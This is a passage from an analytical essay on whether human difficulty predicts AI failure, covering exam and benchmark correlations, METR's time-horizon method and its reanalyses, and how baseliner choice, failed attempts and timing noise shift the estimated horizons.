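A scale that needs no test-takers could in principle cover problems nobody has solved, but rating such a problem's demands requires knowing what its solution involves. Ballon and colleagues had language models compare the difficulty of problems in pairs, which avoids this obstacle because it requires no answer key. The resulting scores for the algebra problems had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human difficulty labels. When the researchers randomly reversed 10% of the models' decisions, the correlation with the original scores fell by less than 6%.

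All of these problems had known answers, so the study doesn't show that the method works on unsolved ones. Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a systematic error, such as mistaking technical wording for difficulty, would not. The two language models that made the comparisons agreed closely, but both could be making the same systematic error. A better test would be to rank open problems now and later check the ranking against how much work it took to solve them.

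The way a model solves a problem might also indicate how hard it is. Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026), in *How Hard is Math?*, gave six language models 1,000 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics. They recorded the length of each solution and the probability the model assigned to its least likely word or word fragment. The best of these measures correlated with experts' difficulty ratings at about 0.35 to 0.40. On 360 problems from the Putnam, a very hard competition for undergraduates, the correlations fell below 0.10.

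The Putnam problems covered only three difficulty levels, which probably lowered the correlations. But contestants' scores on the same problems correlated at 0.80 with the ratings, so the narrow range can't be the whole explanation. People did worse as the ratings rose, while the models' accuracy stayed about the same. The six models were all fairly small, and stronger ones might behave differently.

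Helzerman and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict the ratings from the text of a problem and a human solution. It predicted the exact level for 42% to 57% of problems from the collection it was trained on, but for only 29% to 37% of problems from the other collection. The drop suggests that the model had probably learned partly how hard problems look in one collection, rather than what makes mathematics hard.

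Predictions for school mathematics have been more accurate. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) had language models simulate pupils and estimated each question's difficulty from the simulated answers. Across several models and prompts, the best estimates had correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 with real American pupils' results in grades 4, 8 and 12. Real pupils' answers are already plentiful for this kind of test.

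## Do tasks that are hard for people also defeat AI systems?

Anyone who uses human difficulty to judge an AI system assumes that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the system. Defenders of this assumption predict that success rates will fall steadily as tasks get harder for people, since a task that requires more steps or a rarer idea should be harder for any solver. Sceptics predict little or no pattern, because a language model trained on far more text than any person could read may easily recall an obscure fact but fail a child's puzzle about rotated shapes. The evidence supports each side for some kinds of task.

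### Exam questions

The most direct test uses questions that many people and many AI systems have answered. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used four exams with difficulty figures from real students. On the medical exam, more than 300 medical students had tried each question. The researchers gave the questions to 21 language models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, and fitted a Rasch model to the answers to estimate how hard each question was for AI. The table compares these estimates with the human difficulty figures.

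| Exam | Rank correlation | Questions that over 90% of models solved | The same, among the hardest third for students | Questions most models failed, among the easiest third for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 36% | 22% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 46% | 26% | 0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 55% | 32% | 1.3% |

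All four correlations are positive but weak. On the medical exam, the models did almost as well on the questions students found hardest as on the exam as a whole. Many questions that were hard for students were trivial for the models, but there were almost none that students found easy and most of the models got wrong.

The correlations are weak partly because the exams were too easy for the models. On three quarters of the medical questions, at most two of the 21 models failed. Under the Rasch model, those questions can therefore take only three difficulty values, too few to match the students' finer ranking closely.

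Human difficulty correlates somewhat better with model performance when performance is measured more finely. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) recorded the probability that a model assigned to the correct option, as well as whether it answered correctly. On an exam for physician assistants, the best rank correlation with human difficulty was 0.39 using these probabilities, compared with 0.27 using right-or-wrong scores. On the doctors' exam, the best correlation using probabilities was 0.33. Saturation therefore hides some agreement, but the correlation is modest even with the finer measure.

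Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found still less agreement. They estimated Rasch difficulties for six benchmarks, each from the published answers of more than 4,000 models, and compared them with common measures of human difficulty, such as a question's school grade, experts' ratings from 1 to 3, and answer length. On ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the correlations were weakly positive. On MMLU-Pro, most were near zero or negative. The highest correlations on any benchmark were 0.56 for answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. But the number of steps correlated at −0.08 with AI difficulty in MATH, and answer length correlated at −0.28 in MMLU-Pro.

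These results are weaker evidence against human difficulty than they seem, because the researchers had no data on how often people got the questions right. Age level and answer length are imperfect substitutes, since a hard question for ten-year-olds may be harder than an easy one for thirteen-year-olds, and a long answer may be simple. The human measures also did not consistently agree with one another. The AI difficulty estimates were better supported, because newer models that were not used to make them were less accurate on each successively harder tenth of the questions.

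### Errors on easy tasks

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing tasks. They rated difficulty from 0 to 100 by how often people would expect an average person to fail. The models' accuracy generally fell as difficulty rose, which supports a link between what is hard for people and what is hard for models. But apart from GPT-4 on easy science questions, the researchers found no level of difficulty low enough for a model to be fully reliable. A model that had added 50-digit numbers might still fail to add 3,913 and 92. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard tasks.

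In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by later models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples prove that the errors persisted, but not how common they were. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) counted models' errors on simple benchmarks. On the majority of these benchmarks, most apparent errors came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions. After the researchers removed these flaws, almost every leading model of the time still made mistakes on almost every benchmark.

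This fits with Li and colleagues' finding that there are almost no easy questions that most models get wrong. Each model misses a few easy questions, but which ones it misses varies from model to model. A benchmark designer can therefore assume that questions nearly everyone gets right will be easy for most models, but someone who relies on a single model has to allow for occasional errors on them.

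### Pictures and children's tests

Newer models show a similar pattern on questions about images. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 153 people and 20 models to 960 questions from ten benchmarks. In the fairest comparison, people who read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked got 81% right, while the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 93.5%. Each model solved between 32 and 71 questions that most people missed, and one model missed 353 that most people got right. But of 518 questions that people answered correctly, only two were missed by at least nine of the eleven strongest models that read the image and question together.

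Three benchmarks make up only 30% of the set but account for about three quarters of the questions that people missed and these strong models solved. Many of these questions ask about small details in large images. People saw each image at a fixed size, and the questions were probably hard because they couldn't zoom in. With a magnifying tool, people might have found many of them easy.

Kang and colleagues also used kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, to measure whether people and models missed the same questions. Agreement between a model and the majority of people was at most about 0.4. One person's agreement with the majority of the others averaged 0.63, a more realistic target than perfect agreement. The models therefore shared a good part of the human pattern of errors, but clearly less than another person would.

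*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany on six kinds of test, including vocabulary, mathematics and mental rotation (recognising a shape after it has been turned). The models tended to be more accurate on the tests where the children were more accurate, and this correlation was higher for more capable models. However, six tests are too few to measure a correlation precisely, and the models were much better at vocabulary and much worse at mental rotation than the children's results would suggest.

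Within each test, the correlations were mostly positive but small. Compared with the models, children were better at addition and worse at fractions. Flat shapes were easier than solid ones for children to rotate, but harder for the models. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question in the comparison correctly, so the researchers couldn't calculate a correlation for them.

### Software tasks

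The best evidence for a strong link between human difficulty and AI failure comes from METR's software tasks. METR reported in 2025 that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. In October 2026, Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian examined that link using METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that every doubling of human time adds equal difficulty, and let the data determine the relationship. In their fullest model, a system's chance $P$ of completing a task depends on its ability $\alpha$ and the task's difficulty $\theta$:

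$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha - \beta\,\theta$$

$$\theta = f(\log_2 \text{minutes}) + \text{family effect} + \text{task effect}$$

The slope $\beta$ is the same for every system. The function $f$ converts human time into AI difficulty, and it can rise at any rate or stay flat, but it cannot fall. The family effect covers what related tasks, such as METR's crosswords of different sizes, have in common, and the task effect covers what is specific to one task. The 228 tasks belong to 79 families.

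The model also accounts for the similarity of repeated runs. A system's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of runs, compared with about 60% that the straight-line model implies if the runs were independent. A sixth run therefore adds much less information than the first, and counting them equally would give too much weight to tasks with many runs.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI systems than one that takes 3 minutes. So a system whose time horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both grew tenfold.

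A flexible curve can fit chance patterns in the data, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on tasks that were not used to fit it. They divided the task families into five groups, fitted the models to four, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Both the full model and a simpler one with the same kind of curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures they used. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For most individual systems, however, the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

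The flat stretch may partly reflect how METR measured human time. For 29% of the tasks, METR used experts' values instead of measured times. A 3-minute task and a 25-minute task could also well be equally hard for an AI system if they differ mainly in how long people spend on the instructions and on submitting an answer.

### Two checks on a human scale

Nguyen and Fithian divide the construction of a time horizon into three steps, which would also work with an outside measure other than human time:

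1. Estimate the systems' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from the AI results, for instance with a Rasch model.
2. Fit a curve that predicts a task's AI difficulty from its human time.
3. For each system, find the human time at which the predicted difficulty gives it a 50% chance of success.

Suppose the curve in step 2 gives 3-minute tasks a difficulty of 0, 30-minute tasks 0.3 and 5-hour tasks 2.3. Under the Rasch model, systems with abilities of 0, 0.3 and 2.3 then have horizons of 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours. On any given task, the second system's odds of success are only 1.35 times the first's, but the third's are 7.4 times the second's. (These numbers are invented, but the shape resembles the one in METR's data.)

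*Predictiveness* is whether the time a task takes people predicts how hard it is for AI. If it doesn't, the curve of AI difficulty against human time is flat, and a tiny gain in ability can produce a huge jump in the time horizon. *Comparability* is whether the same multiple of human time means the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale. Across METR's tasks, human time predicts AI difficulty well overall but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, and that range also makes comparability a problem.

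The two checks don't test whether the tasks represent real software work, whether one number can describe each system's ability, or whether human time is meaningful and well measured. Nguyen and Fithian assume all three, and much of the criticism of METR's chart concerns these assumptions.

METR's chart still measures ability well. After rescaling, the full model's ability estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than the corrected horizons do. The order of the systems and the overall trend are therefore sound, even where the labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth has been exponential.

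### Work outside software

The link between human difficulty and AI failure is often much weaker for other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. It treated a time horizon as meaningless if, for most models, the log-odds of success fell by less than 0.25 with each doubling of task length. Competitive programming problems easily met this standard, with success falling even more steeply than on METR's own tasks.

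Video length only weakly predicted whether AI systems answered questions about videos correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 81.7% right on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, its accuracy would drop below half only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. Long videos might just contain more irrelevant material, so METR also ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions labelled with the length of the relevant parts. Its success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points each time that length doubled, too little to distinguish from no effect.

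However, people can skip through a video, so its length doesn't measure the time they need to answer a question about it. METR found a similar problem with SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices, where a job's price did not significantly predict whether o1 would complete it. Both results are good reasons to distrust easy substitutes for human time, but they are not evidence about whether human time itself predicts AI success.

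*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measures difficulty by the time people need. The researchers selected more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations that involve text and that a language model could help with. Experienced workers judged the answers of 41 models and reported how long each task takes a person, from under a minute to over a week. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits, and 60% met that standard.

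Success hardly depended on how long tasks took people. The table shows, for different slopes, how often a system that succeeds on 60% of tasks of some length would succeed on tasks that take people ten times as long.

| Source of the slope | Fall in log-odds per doubling of human time | Success on tasks ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, average for single systems | 0.60 | 17% |
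| METR's software tasks, all systems pooled | 0.33 | 34% |
| METR's minimum for a meaningful horizon | 0.25 | 40% |
| Occupational tasks, all models pooled | 0.08 | 53% |

Pooling strong and weak systems flattens a curve, which probably explains the gap between the first two rows. It doesn't explain the last row, because Mertens and colleagues also fitted a curve to each model separately and found few that were steeper. Subject matter doesn't fully explain it either, because the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was only slightly steeper than the average for all tasks. In about half of the 22 occupational groups, including law and construction, the researchers could not distinguish the slope from zero.

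Mertens and colleagues tested two other explanations. METR's collection includes trivial tasks that take a few seconds, which might steepen its curve, but removing the shortest tasks barely changed the slope. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve for occupational tasks, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. They think the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks have definite right answers, whereas many occupational tasks can be done acceptably in several ways.

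The design of the study may also have contributed. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the model had to answer in no more than 700 words. Someone who takes a week to write a report may spend most of that time finding documents and asking colleagues questions. If the prompt supplies that information, the model's task is much shorter than the worker's. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks that workers considered realistic, but they acknowledge that the format leaves out tasks that depend on files, software or repeated contact with other people.

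### Why the findings differ

A strong correlation can look weak when tasks span a narrow range of difficulty. Suppose human and AI difficulty have a correlation of 0.8 across a wide range of tasks. Among tasks with a third of that spread, the usual formula for a restricted range gives a correlation of about 0.41. A researcher who studied only METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes might have concluded that human time was nearly useless for predicting AI difficulty. A narrow range may also help explain why the children's results predicted the order of whole tests better than the order of questions within a test.

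Noisy ratings have a similar effect. If the true correlation is 0.8, and reliability is 0.5 for the human ratings and 0.7 for the AI difficulties, the expected correlation is $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.7}$, or about 0.47. Noise could therefore explain many of the low correlations with school grades and expert labels. It explains little of the result for the medical exam, where each human difficulty figure is based on more than 300 students.

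Neither problem explains the flat curve for occupational tasks, which covered a wide range of times and left plenty of room for failure. Differences between domains are a more promising explanation. In software, longer tasks often have more steps that depend on each other, and so more chances for a fatal mistake. In other work, longer tasks may involve more reading or typing, which takes a person hours but a language model very little time. METR suspects a similar reason for the weak link between human time and AI failure on video questions, since the number of steps in an answer doesn't grow with the length of the video.

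The link between human and AI difficulty also varies between school subjects. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) notes that the order of difficulty for models is much like the human order on some tests and much less so on others. Models can also have trouble with things that people barely notice. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which combined results from many studies of AI marking of pupils' short answers, found that disagreement between human markers did not predict where models would mark badly. Children's spelling and the way models split words into pieces are among the likely causes of the models' errors.

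Training can weaken the link between human and AI difficulty, even for tasks where it was once strong. A medical student needs hours to study a rare disease, while a model's training text may describe it many times. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can also make hard mathematics routine for a model without improving its ability to recognize rotated shapes.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested whether a language model's internal activity can be used to predict both how hard students found a problem and how often the model will solve it. They used the competition mathematics problems from Easy2Hard-Bench, whose difficulty ratings are based on students' results. They recorded each model's activity before it began its answer and trained a separate *linear probe* for each prediction. A linear probe predicts a quantity from a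 weighted sum of the recorded values. The predictions of human difficulty had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with the true values, compared with only 0.40 to 0.64 for the predictions of the model's own success.

The models therefore contain a good estimate of what people find hard, but this differs from an estimate of their own chances of success. When the researchers also increased the amount of reasoning GPT-OSS-20B did before answering from low to high, the correlation between its predicted difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The model wrote longer solutions to problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

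Lugoloobi and colleagues plausibly conclude that human and model difficulty diverge as models become more capable. The probe for the model's own success became less accurate with more reasoning, but part of this drop may be noise, because the researchers estimated the model's success rates from only five attempts per problem. When the model rarely fails, such estimates distinguish poorly between problems. A better test would use problems hard enough for the model to fail about half of them at every level of reasoning.

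### What each use of a scale needs

Human difficulty is useful for ranking tasks only if it has a high rank correlation with AI difficulty across the tasks and systems in question. Correlations of 0.13 to 0.39 on exams are too low to use for deciding which questions to send to a stronger model. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their probes predicted a model's failures better than human difficulty did at every level of reasoning. By using such probes to choose among models, they matched the accuracy of the best single model on MATH at about 70% lower cost. Removing only the easiest questions requires a much weaker correlation, and human success rates are probably good enough for that.

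Comparing AI systems requires no human data unless the spacing of the scale is based on how long tasks take people. If it is, the scale must pass the comparability check, or equal gains on the chart will represent unequal gains in ability. Rasch abilities avoid this problem on METR's tasks, but they aren't expressed in a human unit.

A claim about a system's level in human terms needs more than a high rank correlation. Success must also fall steeply with human difficulty, and at a similar rate all along the scale. On the occupational tasks, the slope is only 0.08 per doubling, so a system that succeeds half the time needs to improve by just two percentage points for its time horizon to double. Mertens and colleagues calculated that horizons on these tasks doubled every 2.7 months, while failure rates in the same data would take more than two years to halve. They therefore prefer to report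 success rates. Quoting only the doubling time would make progress look far more dramatic than it was.

METR's software tasks that take between 30 minutes and about 30 hours meet these requirements reasonably well. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could become flat or steep again for longer tasks, and that a straight-line fit would not show this. The week-long horizons that METR's newest collection implies are beyond the range they checked.

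## Which people and which attempts set the scale?

Nguyen and Fithian took METR's human times as given. METR got those times by paying particular people to work under particular conditions and then leaving out some of their attempts. So even with the same tasks and AI system, "human level" on any such scale changes with the people chosen, the conditions they work under and the rule for counting their attempts.

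The counting rule matters even for plain success rates. The ARC Prize Foundation kept a puzzle in its second edition only if at least two people had solved it. If ten people try a puzzle and each has a 20% chance of solving it, the chance that at least two succeed is 62%. A puzzle that four in five people fail would therefore probably stay in. The rule works well for removing broken puzzles, but an AI system that fails a puzzle this hard has done no worse than most people.

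Published studies often don't report these choices. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 studies that compared AI models with people, using a checklist that covered how researchers recruited people, ran the sessions, analysed the results and documented these steps. They concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons, although developers often describe their models as "superhuman". Many reports omitted details needed to judge or repeat the comparison.

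Most evaluators test people who are easy to recruit, such as colleagues, students or workers on an online platform. Statisticians call this a *convenience sample*. METR timed its own staff on its shortest tasks, which take seconds. That probably does little harm, since most programmers can pick out a shell script about equally fast. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons adds that it makes no real difference to the trend whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. On longer tasks, the choice of people matters much more. (Romero and colleagues' world-population scale is one attempt to give everyone the same reference group.)

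### Skill and familiarity

Most of METR's baseliners attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They average about five years' experience, but the software engineers have more than the specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's 2025 study. An "hour" of security work on METR's scale may therefore reflect the pace of a somewhat less experienced person than an "hour" of programming does. METR acknowledges in its January note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners.

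Knowing the code makes a bigger difference than any of this. As a check on its results, METR took a small set of real problems from its own software and had both outside contractors and the software's maintainers fix them. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. AI agents solved these problems about as often as their time horizons predicted from the contractors' times, but less often than predicted from the maintainers' times.

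A system with a three-hour horizon measured against contractors would have a horizon of 10 to 36 minutes measured against maintainers. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, that gap equals 8 to 15 months of AI progress.

Both figures are right for their own group. Contractors' times are relevant to a company choosing between an AI agent and a freelancer, and the engineer's own times to one thinking of replacing the engineer who wrote the code. Readers of METR's chart often have the second case in mind. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the chart often suggest AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, most of whom know their employer's business far better than a contractor does on the first day.

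### Pay, tools and the clock

METR records its baseliners' screens and voices to prevent cheating. It pays them a bonus for completing a task and another for finishing faster than other baseliners. The speed bonus should make them work faster than they would on an ordinary working day. It may also make them give up sooner, because someone who has been stuck for hours is unlikely to beat the others and could earn more on a new task.

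Baseliners may not use AI tools, and METR discards attempts by those who do. This rule can have a large effect. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model (gives an existing model extra training). METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 as an assistant. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

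If baseliners could use the latest AI, the human time for a fixed task would shrink with every release. An older system's time horizon would then fall even though the system had not changed. Banning AI tools keeps the unit stable, but the times increasingly reflect a way of working that engineers have given up. Measuring how much an AI agent adds to today's engineers would require times from people using today's tools.

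METR also stops the clock in different ways for different tasks:

- On the shortest tasks, the timer measures only a single step and stops when the person chooses an answer. It leaves out the time needed to get to know a project.
- On most of the others, the time includes reading the instructions and finding one's way around.
- On a handful of research engineering tasks, people tried to get the best result they could, and METR set the human time at eight hours. An AI system succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for between seven and nine hours.

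METR found a jump in AI success rates at about one minute, which is where the first kind of task gives way to the second. The timing rule may not be the cause, because the longer tasks also require an agent to use tools. Even so, the times do not quite meet one of Nguyen and Fithian's conditions for a human scale, that a time should mean the same thing on every task.

### What to do with failed attempts

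People succeeded in 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks in METR's 2025 study. According to the January note, METR left failed attempts out of its human times because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, and counting those attempts as unfinished work would have made the tasks look longer.

Suppose two people finish a task after 2 and 3 hours, and two others give up after 6 and 8 hours. METR would use the geometric mean of the two successful times, $\sqrt{2 \times 3}$, or about 2.4 hours. The two longest attempts would not affect the result.

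*Survival analysis*, a branch of statistics that medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early, treats the failures as unfinished attempts. The third person needed more than 6 hours and the fourth more than 8. The simplest version assumes that everyone has the same constant chance of finishing in each hour, whatever they have done so far. The best estimate of this rate is the number of successes divided by all the hours worked:

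$$\text{rate} = \frac{2}{2+3+6+8} = \frac{2}{19} \text{ per hour}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{19}{2} = 9.5 \text{ hours}$$

This average of 9.5 hours is almost four times METR's figure of 2.4 hours, partly because METR's figure is a geometric mean. If people finish at a constant rate, the geometric mean is always 56% of the average, or 5.3 hours here. But a constant rate is unrealistic, because it makes people as likely to finish in the first ten minutes as in any later ten minutes they are still working. It is more plausible that the logarithms of people's times follow a bell curve. With the spread METR found between its baseliners, that assumption gives a geometric mean of 5.4 hours.

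| Method | Estimate | What it assumes about the two who gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of successes | 2.4 hours | Their attempts contain no information about the task's length |
| Constant rate, ordinary average | 9.5 hours | They would have kept the same hourly chance of finishing |
| Constant rate, geometric mean | 5.3 hours | The same |
| Bell curve of log-times, geometric mean | 5.4 hours | They would have finished eventually, with times spread as METR's baseliners' are |

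METR's reason for leaving out failures is convincing when someone did the work but submitted it in the wrong format, or was never really trying. It is weaker when someone left after six hours because of a family emergency. The emergency had nothing to do with the task, but six hours of honest effort still show that the task takes some people longer than that. Survival analysis was designed for this case. It is unreliable when people leave because they are hopelessly stuck. They might never have finished, so even 9.5 hours could be too low, and a success rate would describe the task better than any completion time.

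Leaving out failed attempts can make very different tasks look alike. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* compares a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours with one that takes 1 to 100. If all times in each range are equally likely and everyone stops after 10 hours, the successful attempts have a geometric mean of about 4.8 hours on both tasks. If everyone worked until they finished, the mean for the second task would be about 39 hours. Only the completion rates, 100% for the first task and 9% for the second, show the difference, and METR's human times don't account for them.

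METR could settle some of this with the recordings it already has. Reviewers could sort failures by cause, drop those caused by technical trouble or lack of effort, and count the others as unfinished attempts. Until someone does this, 2.4 hours is best read as the time successful people took, and they may be unusually quick.

### How much the horizons move

Other conventions have smaller effects. According to the January note, using ordinary averages of successful times instead of geometric means would increase METR's estimated task lengths by about 25%. METR also usually treats every human time as exactly known. The outside analysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also criticises this fault.

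In November 2026 ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons, treating the human times as uncertain. Allowing for the small number of attempts and for tasks that no baseliner had completed made the confidence intervals 14% wider. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, much less than in the example above. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that increase equals about one to two months of progress. Doubling times changed by less than 10%.

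A systematic error had the largest effect. When ErnestScribbler shifted all human times by as much as one baseliner typically differs from another, horizons rose or fell by a factor of 2.3, so a four-hour horizon could be anything from 1 hour 45 minutes to 9 hours 12 minutes. If METR happened to recruit slow people, its time estimates will be too long for every task, and adding more tasks won't correct them.

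If stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks, that would also affect the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether they did. Suppose an ordinary engineer would take 1 hour on an easy task and 16 hours on a hard one. METR times ordinary engineers on the easy task, but the people who do the hard one are twice as fast and finish in 8 hours. If the best AI systems take 16 months to progress from the first task to the second, their horizon has doubled four times, or once every 4 months. METR would record only three doublings, or one every 5.3 months, so progress would look slower than it was.

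This could happen even if METR assigned people to tasks at random. Nearly everyone succeeds on an easy task, so the human time reflects the whole group. On a hard task, the strongest people may be the only ones who succeed, and the time would then reflect only them. People also have some choice about which tasks to attempt, and more confident people may choose harder tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

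The January note suggests that such errors matter little in the long run. METR's tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the longest tasks were recorded at half their true length relative to the shortest, the true range would be 14 doublings, and the doubling time would change by only about 7%. But the note cites a warning from Tom Cunningham, who also works at METR, that most of the longer tasks have no human baselines, so systematic errors in their estimated lengths could distort the measured speed-up in progress in 2025. An error of one doubling matters much more for recent progress because there have been only 5.6 doublings since March 2025.

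### Noise in the task times

Individual attempts at the same task vary a great deal in how long they take. METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions compared baseliners who had completed the same task and found that about 80% of attempts were within a factor of three of the task's typical time. Estimates were less accurate, with about 80% falling within a factor of four on tasks that METR had first estimated and later timed.

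Averaging several successful attempts gives a better estimate of a task's typical time. With four, the geometric mean should be within a factor of about 1.7 of the typical time in 80% of cases. Many tasks have fewer than four successes, and many of the longest have none. When METR updated its collection in January 2026, it reported revising the human times of 26 of the 155 tasks it kept. The task contributor mentioned above distrusts the times for a task with an easy and a hard version, because METR lists the easy version at 18 hours and the hard one at 10.

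Noise of this kind biases the estimates as well as widening the error bars. The tasks with the longest recorded times will include more overestimates than underestimates, because overestimating a task's time makes it more likely to rank among the longest. A strong AI system that succeeds on a "20-hour" task may have done only 12 hours' work. According to the March note, noise should therefore make the 50% horizons of the best systems too long. It tends to make 80% horizons too short, because when a hard task's recorded time is too short, failing it looks like failing an easy task.

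The note estimates the size of the effect by adding artificial noise to the task times, measuring how the horizons change, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction reduced the 50% horizon from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Across the best systems of early 2026, the reduction was about 30%, though the estimate is consistent with anything from 0% to 60%. A cruder check, which treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, reduced recent horizons by only 10% to 15%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the noise made little difference to the 50% horizons.

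Correcting for noise lowers the best systems' horizons, while counting failed attempts raises them by a similar amount. The two corrections come from separate analyses and shouldn't simply be combined, but they make it hard to tell whether METR's published figures are too high or too low. METR had put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In the January note, one of the original study's main authors admits to having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR is still more worried about which tasks are in the collection than about how it timed them.

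### Comparing AI with the baseliners' own success rate

METR's headline figure, the 50% horizon, is the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR's human baseliners succeeded less than half the time on long tasks. Fitting the curve METR uses for AI systems to people's successes and failures from the 2025 study gives a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. GPT-5's is 2 hours 17 minutes, so by this measure it had already overtaken them.

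A task's human time is based only on the people who complete it. If a task is rated at two hours, the people who finished it took two hours, but more than half of those who tried may have failed. METR's horizon therefore compares an AI system with a successful professional, which is a higher standard than a typical professional.

Some critics conclude that a fixed success rate understates how close AI is to human performance. If people complete only a fifth of 16-hour tasks, they argue, a system that also completes a fifth of them is at human level there, yet METR's 50% horizon gives it no credit for that. They propose a *human-relative horizon*, the task length up to which the system succeeds more often than the baseliners. In the notation of METR's formula, where $a$ is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task and $b$ is the fall with each doubling of length, the two curves cross where

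$$\log_2(\text{minutes}) = \frac{a_{\text{AI}} - a_{\text{people}}}{b_{\text{AI}} - b_{\text{people}}}$$

For the baseliners, $a$ is about 2.55 and $b$ about 0.39. For GPT-5, they are 4.1 and 0.58. The table shows the success rates that these values imply.

| Human time | Baseliners | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 56% | 66% |
| 4 hours | 37% | 38% |
| 16 hours | 21% | 16% |

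The success-rate curves for GPT-5 and the baseliners cross at about four and a half hours, twice GPT-5's 50% horizon. The baseliners do better on longer tasks because their success rate falls more slowly.

The critics are right that a 50% success rate has no special connection to human performance. It is also no guide to what an employer should delegate, since some work is only worth automating at success rates of 98% or more, as the January note points out. But the human-relative horizon uses the baseliners' failures as its standard of comparison, even though METR considers those failures too unreliable to use in its task times. A contractor who stops after six hours because the bonus no longer seems worth it counts as unable to do the task, whereas an employee with the same problem would probably carry on the next day or ask a colleague.

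The measure also becomes extremely unstable when the two curves are nearly parallel. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of about 0.40, against 0.38 for the baseliners in the same comparison. Because the denominator, the difference between these slopes, was close to zero, the human-relative horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. Doubling that difference would halve the logarithm of the horizon, reducing the horizon to the square root of its value in minutes, about 15 months.

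Better motivated people would change the answer even more. If the baseliners had completed half of the 16-hour tasks, instead of about a fifth, the human-relative horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 36 minutes, and people would be more reliable than the model on longer tasks. Nobody knows whether a larger bonus would have raised their success rate that far, but that rate is plausible for professionals who are paid to keep going until the job is done.

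## How the selection of tasks moves the result

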